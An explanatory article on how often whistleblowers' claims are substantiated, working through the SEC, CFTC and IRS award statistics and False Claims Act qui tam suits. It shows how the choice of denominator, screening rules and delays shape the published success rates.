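# How often whistleblowers' claims are substantiated, and what the rates say about lone disclosers and AI safety claims

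## What does it mean for a whistleblower's claim to be substantiated?

A whistleblower, or discloser, is a person who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone inside it or to an outsider such as a regulator. Investigators substantiate a report when they find it wholly or partly correct. The substantiation rate is the share of reports in a stated set that investigators substantiate. Published success rates for whistleblowers range from under 1% to over 80%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the publishers count.

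Most of the figures come from a few institutions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decides whether to bring an enforcement case and whether a person whose tip led to it receives a share of the money. The US Justice Department decides whether to take over, or "intervene in", a qui tam suit, which a private person files on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) decides whether there is reasonable cause to believe that an employer punished a worker for reporting. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) requires each member state to designate public authorities, known as external channels, to receive reports of breaches of EU law and decide how to respond. Companies also run their own hotlines and judge the reports they receive.

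### Wrongdoing reports and retaliation complaints

Suppose a hospital clerk tells a regulator that the hospital bills for operations it never performed, and a month later the hospital dismisses her. She may now have two claims, a wrongdoing report about the invoices and a retaliation complaint about the dismissal. The retaliation complaint depends on different evidence, such as the timing of the dismissal, her personnel file, and how the hospital treated colleagues who kept quiet. Investigators could substantiate both claims, neither, or only one. For example, she may have misread the invoices and still have lost her job for speaking up, or the fraud may be real and the hospital may have planned to cut her post before she reported it.

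OSHA's *Whistleblower Investigations Manual* (2022) covers only retaliation complaints. When OSHA upholds a complaint, which it calls a merit finding, it does not rule on whether the employer committed the wrongdoing the whistleblower reported.

The tests differ too. In a memorandum to its investigators, OSHA (2015) confirmed that the standard is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. An earlier edition of the manual, quoted in the National Law Review's *OSHA Issues New Whistleblower Guidance*, explained this as a belief that a reasonable judge could rule for the worker. This is easier to meet than preponderance of the evidence, which requires showing that the violation more likely than not happened. Under EU law, once a worker shows that she reported and then suffered some detriment, the court must presume retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had justified grounds.

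Some statistics mix the two kinds of claim. NAVEX, which sells hotline and case-management software, publishes yearly figures on its clients' cases. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) treats retaliation as one of 24 types of report included in a single overall rate.

### True, proved, acted on, paid

A whistleblower's claim can be true, be proved by an investigator, lead somebody to act, or earn the discloser money. These outcomes don't always occur together in practice, but people who quote a success rate for whistleblowers often treat them as one.

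A clerk's claim about a hospital's invoices can be true and still go unsubstantiated because the hospital has shredded them. The preamble to the European Union's whistleblower directive lists closing a case for lack of evidence among the ordinary responses to a report.

Proof does not guarantee action either. The same preamble covers cases where a company's own enquiry confirms a breach but the company takes no appropriate steps. Among the substantiated reports in the NAVEX data for 2025, 13.7% ended in "No Action". Some of those employers may have had a good reason (the culprit may already have left, for instance), but the figure shows that counting confirmed reports is different from counting punished offenders. There is a similar gap for retaliation complaints under Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which protects workers who raise safety concerns. A merit finding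 does not by itself give the worker a remedy. OSHA's *What to Expect During a Whistleblower Investigation* explains that the Labor Department would then have to sue in a district court unless the parties settle.

Payment is the narrowest outcome, and the share of tips that earn an award is a poor measure of the share that are true. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), an award requires original information, given voluntarily, that leads to a successful action with sanctions above $1 million. The discloser then receives between 10% and 30% of what the authorities collect. An accurate tip about a fraud that ends in a $900,000 penalty therefore does not qualify on its own. Neither does an accurate tip that the enforcement staff never received or did not use. In September 2025 the SEC granted an award to a discloser who had explained complicated transactions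 to its staff, identified key witnesses and saved considerable staff time, but it paid nothing because it had collected nothing by the date of the order.

### Where true reports drop out

Between the discloser and a sanction lie five stages: receipt, screening, investigation, finding and sanction. A true report can disappear at any of them.

A report is counted only if someone records it when it arrives. The European Union lets each member state decide whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports, so the same unsigned letter may count in one country and not in another. In companies, the count depends heavily on what staff write down. In 2025, NAVEX clients that logged reports from every source, including conversations in a manager's office, recorded a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, compared with 1.06 for clients that tracked only the hotline and web form.

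Receipt figures can also swell for reasons that have nothing to do with wrongdoing. Two individuals sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips that the SEC received in fiscal 2025. The senders differ as well. The SEC rewards independent analysis as well as first-hand knowledge, so an outsider who studies a company's accounts can qualify. The EU directive covers only people who learned of a breach through their work; as the EESC's *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* notes, it never defines "whistleblower" and speaks of a "reporting person" instead. (The EESC, or European Economic and Social Committee, is an EU advisory body.)

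Officials next screen the report, before anyone has tested the claim. They check whether the matter falls within their remit, and a true report may not. The EU directive covers listed fields such as public procurement, product safety and nuclear safety, and member states can send quarrels between colleagues to other procedures. An authority without the power to deal with a breach must pass the report to one that has it, and both may then count it. Article 11 also allows member states to let authorities close a report because the breach is clearly minor, or because it repeats an earlier report and adds nothing of substance. Reports closed for either reason may still be true. When authorities receive a large number of reports, they may deal with the serious ones first.

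OSHA's screening rules show how procedure alone can change a rate. OSHA's flowchart of the process for complainants lists late filing among the common reasons for not investigating. If the worker agrees that the complaint falls short, OSHA closes it administratively and doesn't notify the employer. If she disagrees, OSHA dockets the complaint (opens a formal case) and immediately dismisses it. For one group of statutes, under which a worker can take the case to an administrative law judge, the U.S. Department of Labor (2017) told investigators that they could not screen out late or incomplete complaints and had to docket and dismiss them unless the worker withdrew. So the same late complaint can count as a loss for the worker under one statute and be left out of the docketed cases under another.

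Staffing also affects how complaints are screened. When OSHA launched a national pilot to triage complaints faster, it said that having to contact every complainant before closing a complaint, even one plainly unfit for investigation, had put "great strain" on its limited investigative resources. OSHA's *Policy Documents* page lists a new directive on closing complaints at intake, published in March 2026, so figures from before and after that date may reflect different screening.

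An investigation can stall because the report was too vague, or so old that witnesses have forgotten details and documents have gone missing. Investigators also often can't question an anonymous sender. At the median NAVEX client in 2025, only 31% of anonymous reports had a sender who returned to the system even once. A closed file is weak evidence that anyone reached a conclusion, too. NAVEX warns that some clients mark a case closed on the day they refer it to another department, while the inquiry continues there.

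At the finding stage, whether a report counts as substantiated depends heavily on the definitions. NAVEX calls a report substantiated if it proves correct or partially correct, so a discloser who is right about one of five allegations can be counted the same as someone who is right about all five. It calls a report unsubstantiated if it proves inaccurate as reported, though I would not rely on the word "inaccurate". It leaves reports with insufficient information out of the calculation.

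Thousands of organisations have their own investigators decide whether a claim is substantiated. It is safer to read "unsubstantiated" as "investigated but not confirmed", which covers both false claims and true claims that nobody managed to prove.

Even a confirmed report may come too late for a sanction. The SEC reduced eight awards in fiscal 2025 because the disclosers had delayed unreasonably, and it stresses that prompt reports let it act before the time limit for a claim expires. European figures on "follow-up" don't show how many reports were confirmed. The European Union defines follow-up as any action to assess the accuracy of a report or address the breach, including closing the procedure, so an authority could truthfully say it followed up on every report even if it confirmed none.

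### One set of reports, several rates

In an invented example, an agency receives 1,000 reports in a year. It accepts 700 as within its remit and has the staff to investigate 400. Its investigators substantiate 130, find 170 unsubstantiated, and lack enough information to decide the other 100. The agency could accurately publish any of four substantiation rates, depending on whether it divides the 130 by the number of reports received, accepted, investigated or decided.

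| Denominator | Number of reports | Share substantiated (130 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| All received | 1,000 | 13.0% |
| All accepted | 700 | 18.6% |
| All investigated | 400 | 32.5% |
| All decided | 300 | 43.3% |

The highest rate is more than three times the lowest, although all the rates describe the same disclosers, evidence and findings. If five of the 130 reports also earned their senders an award, the agency could report a success rate of 0.5%.

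Changing the screening rules would also change the rate. If the law required this agency to docket and dismiss the 300 reports it had turned away, it would have 600 decided cases instead of 300, and its substantiation rate over decided cases would fall from 43.3% to 21.7%.

The example also shows that we can't work out from any of these rates how many reports were true. The agency reached no finding either way on 700 of the 1,000 reports: it turned away 300, left 300 uninvestigated and could not decide 100. Even if its investigators made no mistakes, which is a large assumption, the number of true reports could be anywhere from 130 to 830. The 13% rate counts all 700 as failures. The 43.3% rate leaves them out, so it describes the whole intake only if those 700 resemble the 300 the agency decided. They probably don't, since agencies tend to investigate the cases that look strongest or most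 serious.

### Honest mistakes and the law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who reasonably believed what they disclosed, even if it turns out to be wrong. Article 6 of the European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe, at the time of reporting, that their information was true. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 similarly protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud.

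Under the preamble to the directive, a person who reports inaccurate information by honest mistake keeps the protection, and motive is irrelevant. Protection also covers people who raise reasonable concerns or suspicions without positive evidence, and those who warn of a breach that has not yet happened but very likely will. It does not cover unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay. Disclosers face penalties only under Article 23, and only if they are shown to have knowingly reported false information.

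The law therefore encourages people to report before they are certain, and some of them will be wrong. Suppose 100 employees each see signs of fraud, and such signs reflect real fraud 40% of the time. If all of them report, about 60 will report fraud that did not occur, though every one of them may have acted reasonably. A group of careful and honest disclosers can thus have a substantiation rate below one half. Finding out how many disclosers lied would require a separate count of cases in which an authority established that the discloser knew the information was false.

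## How many tips to the SEC lead to enforcement?

The SEC publishes how many tips it receives and how many people it rewards, but its annual report for fiscal 2025 doesn't include a count of the tips that opened or advanced an investigation. Anyone who wants a success rate therefore has to divide awards by tips, which gives 0.18% for fiscal 2025, or roughly one award for every 560 tips.

### From tip to award

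SEC staff first review each tip and pass some, but not all, to the Enforcement Division, which investigates and brings cases.

Enforcement staff can use a tip to start an investigation or strengthen an existing one. In one case from fiscal 2025, a discloser received about $2 million for information that led the SEC to open an investigation into a possible ongoing fraud. In another, a group who reported jointly shared about $12 million for leads that widened an investigation and added to the charges.

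The investigation then has to end in a successful enforcement action. If the sanctions from all judgments and orders in the action total more than $1 million, the SEC generally posts a public notice. Disclosers who think their information helped must then apply for an award. The whistleblower programme makes a preliminary recommendation and the Commission issues the final order. In fiscal 2025 the programme made 82 preliminary determinations in favour of an award and 114 against. It also issued 198 "preliminary summary dispositions", which it uses to process claims faster. The award figures leave out disclosers who never apply, even if their tips were useful.

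### Awards and tips in fiscal 2025 and 2026

In the fiscal year ending 30 September 2025, the SEC received about 27,000 tips. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in 31 enforcement actions and denied awards to 275 people. It also barred five claimants from the programme for frivolous award claims.

The 0.18% is 48 divided by 27,000. About 12,000 of those tips came from two people. Excluding them leaves about 15,000 tips and raises the rate to 0.32%, assuming neither person won an award. Their tips therefore cut the apparent success rate of all whistleblowers by almost half.

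The same two people sent over 14,000 of the 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and nearly 7,000 of the 18,354 in fiscal 2023, according to Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program*. Without their tips, about 11,400 remain for 2023 and 11,000 for 2024, compared with a total of 12,322 in 2022. The official count therefore doubled from 2022 to 2024, while the number of tips from everyone else probably fell slightly. Mondaq says the pair found a way to spam the system, but the SEC's report for 2025 does not assess whether their tips were accurate, so they have not been shown to be false.

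The SEC released its fiscal 2026 whistleblower report on 16 November 2026. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) lists 65 awards worth more than $158 million in total. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) reports that the SEC received about 26,000 tips that year and puts the award rate at 0.25%.

The number of awards rose by 35%, from 48 to 65. The phrase "more than double the awards" in Smoak's headline refers to the money awarded, which is an even worse guide to the quality of tips than the number of awards because it depends on the size of the sanctions. The National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* puts total awards at $255 million in fiscal 2024 and about $60 million in fiscal 2025, a drop of roughly three-quarters. The number of awards barely changed, from 47 to 48.

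The count can also change sharply within a year. Wanamaker (2026), in *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, reported that the SEC had denied all 24 award claims it decided between October and December 2025, so a rate based on that quarter alone would be zero.

### Why the award rate is not a substantiation rate

The SEC can't reward a tip until it has finished a case, so most of the people it paid in fiscal 2025 must have sent their tips well before then, when it received fewer. If all 48 awards had come from tips sent in fiscal 2022, the rate would be 0.39% instead of 0.18%. Many tips from 2025 could also still earn awards years from now.

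The counts of awards and tips also use different units. When counting awards, the SEC counts each member of a joint group separately, and counts a person twice if it rewards them in two final orders. If three colleagues send one tip together and win, they add three to the awards and one to the tips. An investor who sends the same allegation five times adds five to the tips.

The SEC brings few cases compared with the number of tips it receives. In fiscal 2025 it filed 456 enforcement actions. According to Legal 500, 303 of these were stand-alone actions. The other 153 were either cases over late filings or follow-on proceedings, which seek to bar or suspend people after a conviction or court order. Even if each of the 303 stand-alone actions had begun with its own tip, only 2% of the 15,000 tips from ordinary filers would have led to a case. The same calculation for fiscal 2023, with 501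 stand-alone actions and about 11,400 tips, gives 4.4%.

The upper limit on this measure therefore fell by more than half in two years. The SEC was bringing fewer cases, and nothing in the figures suggests that disclosers had become less accurate. The decline continued in fiscal 2026, when the SEC (2026) reported 348 actions, 235 of them stand-alone. The National Law Review describes this as the lowest total in more than three decades and says the SEC presented the reduction as deliberate.

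Duplicate tips also lower the rate. If 20 investors report the same Ponzi scheme, all 20 may be right, but the SEC may learn what it needs from the first. Disclosers classified 27% of tips in fiscal 2025 as offering fraud, which is deception in the sale of investments. Many of these tips probably come from separate victims of the same scheme, though the SEC does not give a figure for duplicates.

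Staff may also leave accurate tips unused, and the SEC can miss a major fraud, as it did despite repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff.

Many tips may be wrong or useless, and the prospect of a reward may attract some of them. The award rate can't be used to work out how many. It would also fall if disclosers sent more weak tips while the number of good ones stayed the same. This may already be happening. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, reported that whistleblower lawyers see artificial intelligence producing a surge of tips, though they think some may eventually lead to "compelling" cases.

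### What it means when the SEC denies an award

In fiscal 2025 the SEC gave awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, a success rate of about 15% among people who got a final decision. People generally apply for an award after the SEC has won or settled a case, so the dispute is usually over who deserves credit for the result, and a denial doesn't show that the applicant was mistaken about the wrongdoing.

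The SEC lists its common grounds for denial and its ground for barring repeat claimants. Most of these are unrelated to whether the tip was true.

| Ground | Does it bear on truth? |
|---|---|
| The claimant sent the information only after the SEC or another listed body had asked about the subject | No |
| The information did not come from the claimant's own knowledge or analysis | No |
| The claimant did not submit the information to the SEC as the law requires | No |
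| Enforcement staff never received the information | Very little |
| Enforcement staff did not use the information in the case | Possibly |
| The claimant repeatedly filed award claims that were frivolous or had no plausible link to the case | Possibly |

An employee who truthfully answers an SEC request fails the first test because she did not come forward voluntarily. A person who forwards a newspaper article about a fraud fails the second, even if the article is entirely correct. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* describes a man who told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme. He gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way, and a federal appeals court agreed that this delay disqualified him from an award, whatever the merits of his information.

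A denial is harder to interpret when the reason given is that staff did not use the information. They may have found it false or vague, already known it, or thought it was about a different matter. Claimants and investigators could also reasonably disagree about how much a tip contributed, especially when several people reported the same company.

The SEC's bars for frivolous claims are weak evidence of how often tips are false. The SEC can permanently bar someone who submits at least three award claims that are frivolous or have no plausible connection to the relevant case. It bases the bar on these requests for money, not on the person's tips. Someone who applies for a share of every large settlement is abusing the programme, but could still have sent a true tip about another company. Even if all five people barred in fiscal 2025 had sent only false tips, we could infer little from five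 people about the thousands who sent the rest.

The SEC's listed grounds for denying awards don't include false information. The SEC also doesn't break down the 275 denials by ground, so we can't tell how many involved doubts about accuracy. Its reasons for reducing awards don't include false information either. In fiscal 2025 it cut four awards because the disclosers had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it, which, if anything, put them in a good position to know what happened.

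Denial rates can also rise because the agency becomes stricter. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) found that denials made up roughly 58% of the SEC's award orders in 2022 and 75% in 2023. The firm suggested that a continued rise in 2025 might reflect more conservative leadership, closer scrutiny of claims, and efforts to discourage frivolous and duplicate ones. These are percentages of orders, so they are not directly comparable with the 85% of individuals who were denied awards in fiscal 2025.

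### Awards from the tax and commodities agencies

Two other US agencies also pay whistleblowers. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) rewards information about unpaid tax, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) rewards information about fraud and manipulation in markets for futures and other derivatives. The last column of the table shows each agency's awards divided by the reports it received that year.

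| Agency and fiscal year | Awards | Reports received | Award rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, 2025 | 48 individuals | about 27,000 tips | 0.18% |
| SEC, 2026 | 65 individuals | about 26,000 tips | 0.25% |
| CFTC, 2024 | 15 applications | 1,744 tips | 0.86% |
| CFTC, 2025 | 3 applications | 1,697 tips | 0.18% |
| IRS, 2024 | 105 awards | 5,660 submissions | 1.9% |
| IRS, 2024, by claim number | 700 claim numbers | 14,926 claim numbers | 4.7% |

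The CFTC's rate fell by about four-fifths from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2025, although it received almost as many tips. The National Law Review's *CFTC Received Record Number of Whistleblower Tips in FY 2024* (2024) gives the number of tips for fiscal 2024, and the CFTC (2024) gives the awards. The CFTC also denied 274 applications that year, so about 5% of the applications it decided succeeded. For fiscal 2025, the law-firm site whistleblower.law reports 1,697 tips, around 203 new award applications and only two award orders. Phillips & Cohen's *CFTC's Whistleblower Program has Collected over $3.2 Billion since 2014* reports that these orders granted three applications worth $4.6 million in total.

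With numbers this small, a single case can change the rate a lot. On 23 November 2026 the CFTC announced awards of more than $11 million to 14 people who had helped with one fraud case, nearly five times as many people as it had rewarded in fiscal 2025. Jarvis (2026), in *CFTC Grants $11M To 14 Whistleblowers In Fraud Case*, adds that the agency turned down six others, for reasons including missing documents and information that was not significant to the case.

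Delays probably explain some of the CFTC's low figures. Feller and Schweller complain that valid award claims have sat undecided for more than four years. Feller represents whistleblowers, so he has an interest in faster payment. But the CFTC had 203 award applications and two award orders in fiscal 2025, which is consistent with a backlog.

The IRS appears to reward whistleblowers about ten times as often as the SEC does, but the two programmes have different rules, so this is not good evidence that people who report tax evasion are ten times as likely to be right. According to the IRS's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025), whistleblowers qualify for its main awards only if more than $2 million is in dispute, but the IRS can choose to pay for smaller cases. The SEC cannot pay for cases below its $1 million threshold.

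The IRS award rate also depends on the unit of counting. The IRS divides submissions into claim numbers, which it can track and pay separately. In fiscal 2024 it received 5,660 submissions and created 14,926 claim numbers. The 105 awards that year equal 1.9% of submissions, but they covered 700 claim numbers, or 4.7% of those created. Even 1.9% may be too high, because over 89% of the awards came from paying early for finished parts of a claim, so one submission can earn more than one award.

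Some people have also submitted hundreds of claims to the IRS based entirely on public information. The IRS takes years to pay awards because it must wait until the taxpayer has used up every appeal and can no longer seek a refund. In its 2024 report, the IRS said it was monitoring the collection of several billion dollars associated with whistleblower claims, a large sum compared with the $7.37 billion it had collected thanks to whistleblowers since 2007. Some of the whistleblowers in those pending cases may already have been proved right but not yet be counted among the awards.

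### Counting the tips that investigators used

The share of tips that opened or advanced an investigation would be a much better measure than the share that earned money, because it would include useful tips that led to small penalties. It still wouldn't be a substantiation rate, since investigators can open a case and find nothing.

The IRS made 5,646 disclosures to whistleblowers in fiscal 2024, almost as many as the submissions it received, but that total does not show how many claims it examined. The law requires the IRS to tell whistleblowers both when it refers their claim for examination and when the taxpayer makes a related payment, and to share information about a claim's progress.

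Feller and Schweller write that 42% of the CFTC's enforcement matters involve whistleblowers. If this is right, whistleblowers are very important to the agency's work. But the figure is a share of enforcement matters, not of tips, so it doesn't show how often a tip leads to enforcement. Suppose an agency has 100 enforcement matters and 42 of them each involve one whistleblower. If the agency received 420 tips, one in ten contributed to a matter. If it received 42,000, one in a thousand did.

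Research that compares enforcement cases with and without whistleblowers has the same limitation, because it samples only cases that an agency has already brought. It can estimate whether whistleblowers' involvement is associated with larger penalties or faster proceedings, but it leaves out tips that led nowhere, whether because they were false or because the agency overlooked them.

An audit that followed a sample of tips from the day they arrived would avoid this problem. The CFTC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists a whistleblower audit among the work its auditors began between October 2025 and March 2026.

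## How many False Claims Act lawsuits by whistleblowers succeed?

The Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics*, which cover fiscal 1987 to 2025, can't be used to calculate a success rate for qui tam suits. They count only the suits that relators file and the money that suits bring in, not how many suits ended in a payment. Success should still be easier to measure for qui tam suits than for tips to the SEC, because a court case normally leaves a public record, while people outside the agency may never learn the outcome of a tip.

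*False Claims Act Statistical Year In Review* (McGinty, 2026) covers an earlier step, the government's decision whether to intervene. It reports that the government intervened in 24% of the health care suits that courts unsealed in calendar 2025. The figure comes from a database kept by McGinty's law firm, Mintz, and he doesn't give the number of suits it is based on.

### From sealed complaint to outcome

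A whistleblower starts by hiring a lawyer and preserving evidence, according to Mondaq's *Medicare Advantage Whistleblower Case Ends In $22.5 Million Independence Blue Cross Settlement*. The lawyer sends the government a statement of what the whistleblower knows and files the complaint under seal, which keeps it secret from the public and the defendant.

Judge Willett (2026) describes the procedure in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*. The suit stays sealed for 60 days, which a court can extend for good cause, while the government investigates and decides whether to intervene. If it does, it takes primary responsibility for the case. If it declines, the whistleblower may continue alone in the government's name. The government can still join later for good cause, and it can ask the court to dismiss the suit even if the whistleblower objects.

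A suit that is not dismissed ends in a settlement or a judgment. A defendant who loses pays three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The whistleblower receives 15–25% of the money recovered if the government intervened and 25–30% if it declined. In the case Mondaq describes, the health insurer Independence Blue Cross paid $22.5 million and the whistleblower received $3,825,000, or 17%.

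### Who gets as far as filing

Sending a tip is easy, but a whistleblower who sues needs a lawyer with the resources to investigate and litigate. A lawyer who works for a share of the award has good reason to turn away a weak claim. The complaint must also satisfy Rule 9(b), the federal court rule that fraud allegations be specific. After filing, the whistleblower may have to keep quiet about the case for years, then find the money for a trial if the government declines to take it over.

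These costs probably explain much of the gap between the 1,297 qui tam suits of fiscal 2025 and the SEC's roughly 27,000 tips. They should also make qui tam suits stronger than tips on average, so a success rate for relators would overstate the rate for everyone who suspects fraud at work.

Most relators have seen the defendant up close. In the health care suits that McGinty's firm tracked in 2025, about three-quarters of relators were current or former employees of the defendant, and over half were former employees. McGinty adds that former employees often have "an axe to grind", which gives them a motive to exaggerate, though their claims may still be true.

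### Why filings jumped in 2025

Whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits in fiscal 2025, up 32% from 980 in fiscal 2024. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* describes this as the highest number in a single year.

Much of the increase came from data miners, who search public government data for signs of fraud and may file many suits. According to Justice Department figures in the National Law Review's *US Department of Justice Announces New Initiative for Data Miners*, they have filed over 45% of all qui tam suits since fiscal 2024. Relators of all kinds filed more than 780 suits in the first half of fiscal 2026.

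Relators filed about 3,060 suits over those two and a half years. If data miners filed 45% of them, other relators filed about 670 a year, compared with an average of 657 suits a year from fiscal 2018 to 2023. The comparison is rough because data miners may also have filed some of the earlier suits, but it suggests that the number of insiders filing suits has hardly changed.

Many data miners looked for fraud in the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to businesses during the pandemic. A data miner might compare the published list of borrowers with other records and flag a company that seems to have claimed more staff than it had. The mismatch could be a typing error rather than fraud, and the False Claims Act covers only false claims made knowingly. The Justice Department has told data miners to consider innocent explanations and be ready to show how their data suggest that a claim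 was both false and made knowingly. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Civil Division Launches ‘FOCUS’ Initiative To Enhance Partnerships With 'Data-Miner' Whistleblowers*, the department says data miners' suits over these loans have "a lower overall success rate" than cases it started itself.

Data mining doesn't explain the whole increase. *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, by TAF Coalition, which promotes qui tam suits, attributes the increase "almost entirely" to fraud outside health care and defence. But in the department's tables, that category accounts for 221 of the 317 additional suits, or 70%, while 88 were about health care and eight about defence.

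### Is intervention a sign of merit?

The government investigates before it decides whether to intervene, so its decision should be some evidence of whether the claim is true. Consistent with this, suits the government intervened in or otherwise pursued have brought in $53.1 billion since October 1986, compared with $7.9 billion from suits it declined.

In health care, suits the government declined to join account for 14% of the money recovered through qui tam (whistleblower) suits. McGinty says the 24% intervention rate, the share of suits the government joins, is consistent with past years. If that rate held for the whole period, the average health care suit the government joined brought in about 19 times as much as the average one it declined.

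I would not read that ratio as a measure of how much more often backed relators are right, because some of the difference would remain even if declined suits were just as accurate. The government's investigators and lawyers make any suit easier to win, and the government may favour suits with more money at stake.

The government's decision to decline a suit is weaker evidence about the suit's merit than a decision to intervene. McGinty writes that limited resources will always force the government to decline two-thirds to three-quarters of qui tam suits. It would have to decline most of them even if all were sound. The largest False Claims Act verdict came in a suit the government had declined.

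The government declines to intervene in about three-quarters of suits, so the overall success rate depends mainly on how declined suits turn out. Suppose, hypothetically, that 90% of intervened suits and 10% of declined suits end in a payment. With an intervention rate of 24%, the overall success rate would be 29%. If 30% of declined suits ended in a payment instead, it would be 44%. A high success rate among intervened suits would therefore be weak evidence of how often whistleblowers' suits succeed overall.

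Some suits also fail for reasons unrelated to whether their claims are true. Brook Jackson worked for Ventavia, a company that ran clinical trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, and sued over the scientific integrity of the trials. The government declined to intervene but later sought to have the suit dismissed. It argued that her claims lacked merit, but also that they conflicted with public-health policy and would impose heavy litigation burdens, neither of which depends on whether she was right. In November 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal as within the trial judge's discretion.

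In another case, a Florida judge dismissed a doctor's suit over alleged Medicare fraud in 2024 on the ground that the Constitution did not allow private relators to bring such cases. According to the National Law Review's *The Battle Continues*, an appeals court overturned that ruling on 1 September 2026 but left other constitutional objections for the trial court to consider. For almost two years, the suit had counted as a failure even though no one had decided whether the fraud took place.

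Dismissals may become more common. Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026) describes revised guidelines that encourage prosecutors to end more qui tam suits, including ones they had declined to join. Paul Perkins, who helped oversee the revisions before he joined a law firm that defends companies, said the government would consider merit among other factors.

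### Comparing suits with recoveries

Whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits in fiscal 2025, and such suits brought in over $5.3 billion of that year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. As with SEC tips and awards, dividing the money by the number of suits would be misleading, because the Justice Department says the money came from "these and earlier-filed" suits. McGinty notes that the fiscal 2025 suits remain largely under seal, and that the health care cases unsealed in 2025 had often been filed five or even ten years earlier.

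Counting cases instead of dollars doesn't solve the problem. Covington, a law firm, reports that the Justice Department counted a record 566 False Claims Act settlements and judgments in fiscal 2023. The number of new cases to compare them with could be any of the following:

| Possible denominator | Number | 566 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Qui tam suits filed in fiscal 2023 | 712 | 79% |
| All new matters in fiscal 2023, including those the government started | 1,218 | 46% |
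| All new matters in fiscal 2018, five years earlier | 783 | 72% |

None of these percentages is a success rate. The first divides results from all kinds of cases by qui tam suits alone, and the second includes many new cases that had no time to finish. The third allows for delay, but not all cases take five years, and a case against several companies can produce more than one settlement. As with tips, a sound estimate would require following one year's suits until they had all ended, which could take well over a decade.

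Unsuccessful suits also take a long time. On 30 September 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled against a relator in a suit with a 2016 docket number. She had alleged that the drug company Janssen Biotech gave doctors' practices free services as illegal kickbacks. According to Arnold & Porter's *A Large Evidentiary Hole* (2026), she lacked evidence both that the company had provided anything unlawful and that it had acted knowingly and wilfully. Her suit was pending for ten years, during which nobody could count it as a success or a failure. A relator who correctly describes what a company did can still lose because she cannot prove what its managers knew.

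### How one verdict distorts the money

Whistleblower (qui tam) suits that the government declined to join brought in $2.29 billion in fiscal 2025, or 43% of all qui tam recoveries. Most of that money came from one case, so the total is not strong evidence that whistleblowers often succeed without government support.

In 2012 two whistleblowers sued Janssen Products, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, over its promotion of two HIV drugs. A jury found the company responsible for nearly 160,000 false claims. In 2025 a judge ordered Janssen to pay $360 million in triple damages and $1.28 billion in penalties, according to Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award* (2026). Without this $1.64 billion judgment, the declined suits' share falls from 43% to about 18% ($0.65 billion of $3.70 billion). If we also exclude a $290 million judgment against CVS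 Caremark, which TAF Coalition says is under appeal too, the share falls to about 11%.

The appeals court could still overturn Janssen's loss. It heard the case on 18 March 2026, and Law360's *Jessica Penelow, et al v. Janssen Products LP* reports that the judges expressed uncertainty about the evidence and the jury instructions. The court then appointed a special mediator. The appeal was still pending when Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) came out on 12 October.

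The size of the judgment is also a poor guide to the size of the fraud. The jury's verdict implies that the government lost $120 million. The company owes almost 14 times that amount because the damages were tripled to $360 million and it must also pay penalties averaging about $8,000 for each false claim.

The rewards paid to relators show how little of the money from declined suits the department has collected. It calculates rewards from what it has collected, and the law entitles relators in declined suits to at least 25% of the proceeds. In fiscal 2025, they received $44 million, less than 2% of the $2.29 billion.

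The declined suits' share also varies widely from year to year. It was 2% in fiscal 2014, 60% in fiscal 2022 and 12% in fiscal 2024. A few large cases probably caused most of the change between 2014 and 2022, since relators can't have become 30 times as accurate. Covington found that six cases produced nearly 60% of all the money in fiscal 2025. More than 200 pandemic fraud settlements brought in just over $230 million, or about 3% of the total, so the dollar figures barely reflect a relator who correctly reported a small fraudulent loan.

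### Do rewards attract weak suits?

During the Second World War, some relators copied the Justice Department's criminal indictments into their own lawsuits to claim a share of the money recovered. Mondaq's *DOJ’s Civil Fraud Section Announces “FOCUS” Initiative, Bolstering FCA Enforcement Capabilities* reports that Congress has since amended the law several times to reward insiders who have valuable information and discourage opportunists who don't.

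Critics think the rewards still attract too many opportunists. The department has to investigate every suit, and companies have to pay to answer allegations that may be meritless. In the Janssen appeal, the US Chamber of Commerce and another business group called relators "self-appointed bounty hunters". Experts quoted in Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* say AI is helping people search public data for cases, which exposes more companies to potentially false allegations.

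Relators earn a reward only if they win, so a weak suit wastes their time and their lawyer's. This should deter an insider who spends years on a single case much more than someone who can produce complaints in bulk. The pandemic settlements of fiscal 2025 averaged about $1.1 million, and a 15% share of that is $165,000. If a data miner could prepare each suit for $10,000 (an invented figure), he would make a profit even if only one in 16 succeeded.

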